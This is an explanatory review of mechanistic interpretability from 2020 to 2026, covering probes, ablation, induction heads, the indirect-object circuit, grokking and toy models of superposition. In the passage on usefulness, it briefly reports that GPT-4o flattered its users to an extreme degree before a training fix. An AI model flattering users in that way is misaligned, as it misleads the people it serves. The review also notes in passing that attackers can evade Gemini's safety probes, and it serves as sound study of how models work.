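# Progress in mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2026: from toy models of superposition to circuit tracing in production models

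## What it means to understand a neural network, and how progress can be measured

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers usually compare the work to reverse engineering. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens it to recovering readable source code from a finished program's machine instructions alone.

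A neural network is a long calculation made mostly of multiplications and additions. An input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, goes in as a list of numbers, each layer transforms the list in turn, and the final list is the answer. The result depends on the weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies what it receives. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses their values. Training starts with random weights. It then runs the network on examples, measures the error in the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

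The builders of a model can look up every weight, and every intermediate number on any input, and still not know what those numbers are for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, summarised this in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as "you're sort of growing it." By September 2026, according to Axios, every frontier lab (a company building the most capable models) had a team studying what its own AI was doing.

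Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a neural network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is demanding because it goes beyond ordinary testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

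### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of layers then updates these lists, and a final step, the unembedding, turns the last token's updated list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

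The residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position, runs between those two ends. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

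Each layer has two parts. One part, the attention heads, moves information between tokens. If x_j is the residual stream at token j, a head adds Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij · W x_j to the stream at token i. The number A_ij sets how much the head draws on token j, and the matrix W sets what it copies from there. Researchers can therefore study where a head gets its information separately from what it copies. Without attention, a transformer could predict the next token only from the current one, which is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack" but not enough for most predictions.

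The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, is made up of neurons and works on each token position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function (in the simplest version, negative values become zero), and adds the result back to the stream's entries, scaled by a fixed weight for each entry. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain a hundred neurons for every entry in the stream. The stream is hard to read because all these neurons add their results to the same entries.

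Each of these parts produces numbers on a given input, called its activations. Activations change with every prompt, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

### Features, circuits and probes

Some neurons represent one thing, but polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are common. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore usually work with features instead of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed set of weights for those activations. The point's position along the direction is a single number that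 can measure, for example, how positive the text is. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that networks store more features than they have dimensions.

A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out a recognisable piece of computation. Researchers study features to learn what the network represents at some point, and circuits to learn how it computed that representation and how it uses it afterwards.

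A linear probe is an easy way to find a direction for a property the researcher already has in mind. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier on them, which means finding one weight for each entry in the list of activations. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with artificial film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filled in with either two positive words or two negative ones. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and trained a probe to separate positive from negative. They also tried four other methods, including subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, that subtraction and the probe gave almost the same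 direction, with a cosine similarity of 99% (100% would mean identical directions).

### Two causal tests

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, since a thousand numbers will contain information about many things that don't affect the output. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

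Ablation means removing part of a network's computation and measuring how the output changes. It can remove a whole component, or only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length one, the ablated list is h − (h·v)v. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction while a model classified real one-sentence film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. For a model that starts at 100% on a two-way choice, this would mean a fall to 62%. Removing the direction only at commas accounted for nearly half of the loss. Commas carry no sentiment themselves, so the model had evidently stored the tone of the preceding words there for later use. A probe trained only on adjectives would not have revealed this.

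Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction during a run, changing h to h + cv for a chosen strength c. When Tigges and colleagues started with an enthusiastic review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction, the continuations became steadily more negative but stayed coherent. A related method, patching, replaces some activations with those from a different prompt. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs "the capital of France is" with some activations copied from "the capital of Italy is" and sees which of them push the answer from Paris towards Rome. This test cannot detect what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

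All these interventions can push activations to values the network would never produce on its own, so a change in the output may reflect general damage. The standard safeguard is to compare with a random intervention of the same size. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this comparison can matter. The researchers extracted directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models (0.5 and 3 billion parameters) and trained probes to classify each tweet as positive or negative from its eight emotion scores alone. The probes were 88.66% and 90.70% accurate. The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the activations and, as a control, removed random directions, scaled so that both changes were equally large. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing the random ones.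 On film-review sentences the difference was about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The gap between 76% and one or two points partly reflects the stricter comparison made by Khan and colleagues. They removed directions fitted to emotion labels, and only as much of them as the matching allowed, while Tigges and colleagues removed the whole of a direction fitted to sentiment itself. Still, a reader who saw only the 90% would greatly overestimate what the emotion directions do in these models.

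### Four yardsticks

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers had no consensus on what they were studying or how to evaluate results. Since then, researchers have mostly reported progress on four measures: the size of the model studied, the share of its computation that the explanation accounts for, the faithfulness of the explanation, and its usefulness for a task someone cares about.

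Model size is the easiest measure of progress to check. The sentiment experiments of 2023 used models of 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial product. Size matters partly because the abilities people worry about appear in large models, and partly because large models take more compute to study. An ablation typically needs a new run of the model for each component it tests, and large models have many components.

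To measure how much of a model's computation an explanation accounts for, researchers commonly replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model gets. Sharkey and colleagues cite such a test by Gao and colleagues (2024), who used a learned dictionary of 16 million features to rewrite GPT-4's activations. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Prediction improves slowly as training compute grows, so a fairly modest loss of quality corresponds to a large cut in equivalent compute. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that the dictionary missed nine tenths of the features, though what it left out was clearly not negligible.

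Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the original model does, and it has a weak and a strong sense. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls the weak sense behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and the strong sense explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. An explanation with only behavioural faithfulness may still provide what *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), following earlier philosophers, calls functional understanding, or knowing what a thing is supposed to do without knowing how it does it. The completeness test in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is one check on explanatory faithfulness. It replaces everything outside the explanation with values from a neutral baseline; if the behaviour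 survives, the explanation contained enough to produce it. Average results can hide poor matches on individual examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work by Miller and colleagues in which circuits approximated a model well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples.

Usefulness is hard to establish because a method has to beat what people would have done without it. Khan and colleagues found that their emotion scores could correct some of the models' mistakes on 20,000 Amazon reviews, but a correction that used only the model's own output scores often worked equally well. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a clearer case. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as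 is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. Potts, who works in the field and is optimistic about it, wrote in August 2025 that he still could not point to a success story for safety.

A result can score very high on some of these measures and very low on others. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is an example. It studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained only to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 113. The network turned each number into an angle on a circle, combined the two rotations, and scored every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It did this at five different frequencies w at once. All five cosines equal one for the right answer, but for wrong answers they differ and largely cancel.

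This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all. The case also shows why behavioural faithfulness is a weak test. The explanation "it adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is too big" predicts every correct answer but is wrong about every step. Few results come close to this one on share and faithfulness, but it ranks near the bottom on size, and calculating remainders doesn't require a transformer.

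Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes did about as well as a full language model set to the same task, with a tiny fraction of the compute, because the probes read activations that Gemini already produces. Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones, and determined attackers can still get past the probes. They do a job that Google wanted done on a frontier model, but they explain almost nothing about how Gemini processes such a request.

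Improving a method on one measure can also make it worse on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that enforcing greater sparsity, so that fewer features are active at a time, can make each feature look cleaner but discard information that a faithful account needs.

### Tractability, and what would count as a qualitative advance

Whether understanding large models is tractable depends on how the work grows with model size. A complete account of a 512-neuron network took a small team some months at most. If the effort or the length of the account grows in proportion to the number of parameters, no team will produce one for a production model, and nobody could use it if they did. Potts reports a stronger worry, that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, so quickly that they become useless. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people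 built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. That seems right about access, since researchers can record every signal in a network and rerun it with one change, which biologists cannot do with a cell. It leaves open whether a short and faithful account of a large model exists. The other half of the question is whether progress since 2020 gives good reason to expect more.

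Measuring progress also requires asking what kind of progress has occurred. Olah and colleagues compared their work to early microscopy and argued that the microscope did more than add precision, because cell biology "isn't just more careful zoology". By that reasoning, a result is a qualitative advance if it lets researchers answer a kind of question that earlier tools could not answer at any budget. Making probes a thousand times cheaper would fail this test, because a rich enough laboratory could already have trained them. Moving from probes to ablation would pass, because no number of probes will show whether a model uses the information they find. An advance can pass the test without being recognised or useful right away. By Olah and colleagues' account, microscopes languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings, which included the first picture of a cell.

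## 2020 to 2022: the first circuits, traced by hand

Before 2020, most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued for studying single neurons and even single weights, for thousands of hours if necessary. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be understood. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be understood. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

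Universality would make interpretability much more tractable, because a circuit found in one model would save work on the next. Without it, researchers would have to start again with every model or, as Olah and colleagues put it, concentrate on a few important ones and hope that they stop changing every year.

### Curves, cars and dogs

The best-supported features in the essay were curve detectors, neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. As part of the evidence, the researchers generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, and the images contained curves. They also gradually rotated a photograph that excited one detector, and that detector stopped responding while the one for the next orientation became active.

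Other evidence came from the weights. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The large positive weights trace the curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for a small matching arc at each point along it. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the result behaved much like the trained detectors. This was a demanding test because a wrong account would be unlikely to produce a working detector. Many smaller weights remained unexplained.

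A circuit for cars was more puzzling. One neuron in a later layer detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The researchers would have expected another car detector in the next layer, but the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons: as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell the two apart. (Researchers re-examined this circuit in 2026.)

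The evidence for universality was weaker, and the essay described it as anecdotal. Curve detectors appeared in four well-known image networks, but nobody had yet checked systematically whether the same circuits produced them.

### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

Image networks of this kind have no attention heads, so studying language models required new methods. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs.

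A head adds Σ A_ij · W x_j to the residual stream at token i. The weights A_ij, which set how much the head takes from each token j, come from two learned matrices, W_Q and W_K. The head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i for the current token and a key k_j = W_K x_j for each token up to and including it. The product q_i · k_j measures how well the query and key match, and the softmax function turns these scores into the weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to one. The information the head copies from each token depends on two other matrices, since W = W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call W_Q and W_K the QK circuit, and W_O and W_V the OV circuit.

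In a one-layer model without MLPs, researchers can multiply these matrices into tables that link input tokens directly to output scores. The tables contain patterns such as "keep … in mind", where the current token is "in" and an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely. They also explain a kind of error the researchers often saw. The QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", while the OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", so a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

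With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, so a faithful account of even the simplest transformers was long. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to that of a large database, whose workings can be fully understood even though nobody can hold its contents in their head.

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer wrote, so the model can do something a one-layer model cannot. The main result is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by predicting B after A B … A. For example, if each word is one token and a story that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head predicts "Dursley".

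1. At "Dursley", a first-layer head attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the stream. The stream at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a second-layer head forms a query from the current token, "Mrs". It forms its keys from the records of preceding tokens, so the best match is at "Dursley".
3. The second-layer head therefore attends to "Dursley", and its OV circuit copies that word's identity into the stream at the second "Mrs".
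4. The unembedding turns this into a higher score for "Dursley" as the next token.

A single layer cannot do this, because without the first head the stream at "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it. The researchers tested whether the heads follow a general rule, rather than rely on familiar word pairs, by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places. Elhage and colleagues later found a software bug that had hidden some connections between heads. Correcting it showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, but their account of the main mechanism still held.

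### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models can pick up a task or pattern from the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of it, even in large models. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

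In models with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. (A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability.) Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. This evidence is correlational, so something else that formed at the same time could have caused the rise.

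Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which gives a single layer what it needs for induction. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. This suggests that induction is enough to produce the jump, but a large model might still use other mechanisms. In another experiment, the researchers removed heads from trained small models. Removing the induction heads from attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For small models with MLP layers, they considered the same test only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

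They had no such ablations for their full-scale models. They estimated that the compute needed for a full set grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much. For large models they relied on the timing and on examples. One head in a 40-layer model, for instance, copies random sequences but also helps to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Two years later Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, still described the match in timing as an "interesting coincidence". It is well established that induction heads exist and matter, but the claim that they produce most in-context learning in large models went beyond the causal evidence.

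### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a complete behaviour in a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits across all prompts.

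They introduced a method called path patching. The researchers ran the model on one of these sentences but replaced one head's output with its output on a version containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only a chosen destination, such as the final scores, and only directly, not through other heads. If the margin between "Mary" and "John" shrank, that head was sending useful information straight to that destination. They started from the final scores and worked backwards through the heads that affect those scores.

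The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", one group of heads detects that the name has already occurred and records where. Induction heads help with this, which is quite different from predicting the next token. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two other heads make the correct answer less likely, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident.

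Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the margin, but the test was too easy, because a smaller circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads did about as well. When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. That ablation alone would have made the name movers seem to hardly matter.

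The researchers therefore added a completeness test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model to check whether both changed by the same amount. The differences were small for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. A deliberate search for bad cases found differences as large as 3.09, most of the original margin, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The circuit also left out the MLP layers. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed almost any one of these layers, but it could not do it at all when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

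The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. The model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". They acknowledged that somebody could have found such sentences without the circuit.

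Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the known circuit provides a comparison for the paper's findings. The circuit's fame also makes it harder to test whether AI systems can discover circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

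### A network that learned to add

The earlier example of a nearly complete explanation was of a one-layer network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues originally studied this network to understand grokking, a puzzle about training. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%.

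The first clue to the algorithm was that activations throughout the trained network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. The embedding represents each number n as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn). The attention and MLP layers then multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using the trigonometric identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine. Because 113 steps lead exactly back to the start of the circle, the network never has to subtract 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71. The ordinary sum is 126, which lands on the same point as 13, so the answer is 13.

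This account also holds for single neurons. A formula with a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss (the measure of error used in training) rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

Because the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could go back and measure how much the network relied on it at each stage of training. The network memorised answers for about the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the circular algorithm gradually took over, but accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved, so ordinary tests of behaviour would have missed the change. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The method is seriously limited because the researchers needed the finished network to know what to look for, and they could not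 predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), grokking is still the setting where this way of tracking training has worked most completely.

Later work on the same task is evidence against universality. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers learn one of two algorithms for modular addition, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". If two networks can solve a task this simple in different ways, an explanation of one large model may not apply to another.

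### From GPT-2 to Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model, once it has worked out the right answer to a multiple-choice exam question, finds the matching letter. Researchers could not have studied this ability in small models, because even a 7-billion-parameter version scored only 26% when it had to give the letter, about chance, while the 70-billion version scored 68%.

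Finding the important components was fairly easy. The final scores are essentially a sum of the components' contributions, so the researchers could measure every component's direct effect on a question in a single run. Out of more than 5,000 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly switched to the first question's answer. Some heads gather information from the text of the correct answer. Others, which the researchers called "correct letter" heads, use that information to attend to the matching letter and copy it.

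Working out what information these heads use was harder. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode something like "second item in a list", in which case the choice of labels should not matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. Changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference, so the guess was partly right, but something in the heads is specific to the usual letters.

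The study is good evidence that researchers can locate a circuit in a large model with reasonable effort. It is much weaker evidence that they can understand the circuit, because it covered only the last part of the computation and did not examine how Chinchilla determines the correct answer, which is what most people would want explained.

### What stood in the way

Each of these circuits took a lot of skilled labour. Nanda and colleagues wrote that even their tiny network had required "significant amounts of manual effort", and that larger models would need automated methods. Checking a circuit can be as hard as finding it. A full completeness test covers every subset of the circuit's components, and the number of subsets doubles with each added component, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them.

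The tasks were also narrow, and researchers had chosen them partly because they already knew an algorithm that would solve them. The indirect-object circuit explains how GPT-2 small handles sentences built from 15 templates. When researchers first looked at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found some heads acting on the output that did not fit the pattern from GPT-2 small. Covering a general-purpose chatbot's behaviour one sentence type at a time seems infeasible.

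Automation might help with both problems, but it alone would not make the neurons readable. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, had proposed understanding all the neurons first and then the weights between them. The second step depends on the first, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell which matter.

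Elhage and colleagues had little success finding neurons with one clear meaning in the MLP layers of language models, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Researchers therefore traced language-model circuits mainly through attention heads, and either left the MLP layers out or treated each one as a single block. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition was the cause, but they had no list of a full-sized model's true features to check this against.

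## 2022: toy models of superposition

In a small artificial problem, researchers can choose the true features and then check how a network stores them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used such problems to test whether a network trained in the usual way ever represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern version of this idea to studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh, and Olah and colleagues had used it in 2020 to explain why a car signal ended up in neurons that mainly detect dogs. But as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had clearly demonstrated superposition in a neural network.

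### Polysemantic neurons with and without superposition

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. If a layer has 500 neurons and represents 2,000 features, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so many neurons must respond to more than one feature.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features and two neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, both neurons are easy to interpret. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and the layer holds the same information.

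Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the stream's individual entries to mean anything. But in MLP layers, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. The polysemantic neurons that researchers kept finding there therefore needed an explanation.

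### The model

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues call such features sparse and argue that many real features are like this, since most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most parts of most images do not contain a dog's head. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then reconstruct x from it:

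h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network stores feature i along the direction W_i, which is column i of the matrix W. The list h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The network reconstructs feature i by taking the dot product of h and W_i, adding a bias b_i, and applying the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where the importance I_i weights the error on feature i.

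When n is larger than m, the directions cannot all be at right angles. If two directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the other, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear case, representing more features than there are dimensions is never worth the added overlap, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

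The ReLU can remove some of the errors caused by overlapping directions. Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. Before the ReLU, the reading for an inactive feature j is W_j · W_i + b_j. If this is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value, so an overlap between directions that point away from each other causes no error. A slightly negative bias also removes the effect of small positive overlaps, although it weakens real signals a little.

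Interference is then most harmful when several features are active at once. If each feature is independently active with probability p, two particular features are active together with probability p², which is tiny when p is small. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains that a network that must handle every combination of its features needs room for all those combinations, but if most of them almost never occur, it can use their room to store other features.

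### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that can be worked out by hand has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when active takes a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

One option is to store the first feature exactly and always guess the mean of the second, p/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of the second feature. The average square of a uniform value between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so this variance is p/3 − (p/2)², or p/3 − p²/4.

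The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the network outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second:

- If neither feature is active, h is 0 and both outputs are correctly zero.
- If only the first is active, at 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, both correct.
- If only the second is active, at 0.7, then h = −0.7 and the outputs are 0 and 0.7, again correct.
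- If both are active, at 0.7 and 0.4, then h = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.4.

When both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two independent uniform values is 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

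| Probability that a feature is active | Store one, guess the other's mean | Store both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.0975 | 0.2700 |

Sharing the dimension gives about one-ninth the loss of not sharing it at p = 0.1, and nearly three times the loss at p = 0.9. The losses are equal when p²/3 = p/3 − p²/4, which gives p = 4/7, so superposition has the lower loss when p is below about 0.57.

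The exact threshold depends on the setup. For features that are either on or off, Shi and colleagues get a threshold of 1/2 when the network outputs zero for the missing feature. Outputting the mean instead would lower the threshold to 1/3. In a comment that accompanies the toy-models paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases exactly and found another solution, which Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features are common and important, they can point in almost the same direction. In the example above, the network would output the average of the two features for both, and its loss would be p/3 − p²/4, exactly the same as if it stored only one.

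In the on/off version, the ReLU readout recovers almost all of the features' variance as they become rarer, but no linear readout recovers more than half, however rare they are. A low score from a linear probe on a real model therefore does not necessarily mean that the feature is absent.

### Ignored, dedicated or shared

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks on the two-feature problem to see which solutions they would reach. They varied how often the features were active and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first, training ten networks for each setting. The networks ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. The more important feature got the dimension when the features were common, but the two usually shared it when they were rare.

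The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, so the researchers described them as phase changes, like water freezing. Their calculations also gave sharp boundaries, because each way of storing the features has its own loss curve and the best choice switches abruptly where two curves cross, as at 4/7 above. McGrath's exact solution showed that some of the other changes are gradual.

In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features went into superposition first, and the most important ones did so only when all features were very rare. This fits observations of real networks, where some neurons respond to a single feature and others respond to several.

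The arrangements of the directions were more surprising. In networks with 30 dimensions and 400 equally important features, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that shares with nobody scores 1. In an opposite pair, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

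| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction of a dimension each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many such groups fit into one network at right angles to each other, so features interfere only within their own group. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere spread out as they repel each other. This makes sense because reducing interference also pushes feature directions apart.

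The triangle shows both why these arrangements work and how they fail. Its three directions are 120 degrees apart, so a single active feature produces negative readings for the other two. The ReLU sets these to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no method of reading h can distinguish the two cases.

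Which features share a dimension also depends on which ones occur together. The network tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together at right angles or, when there was too little room, side by side. When room was tightest, it merged them into one. This fits Olah and colleagues' explanation of the mixed car and dog neurons.

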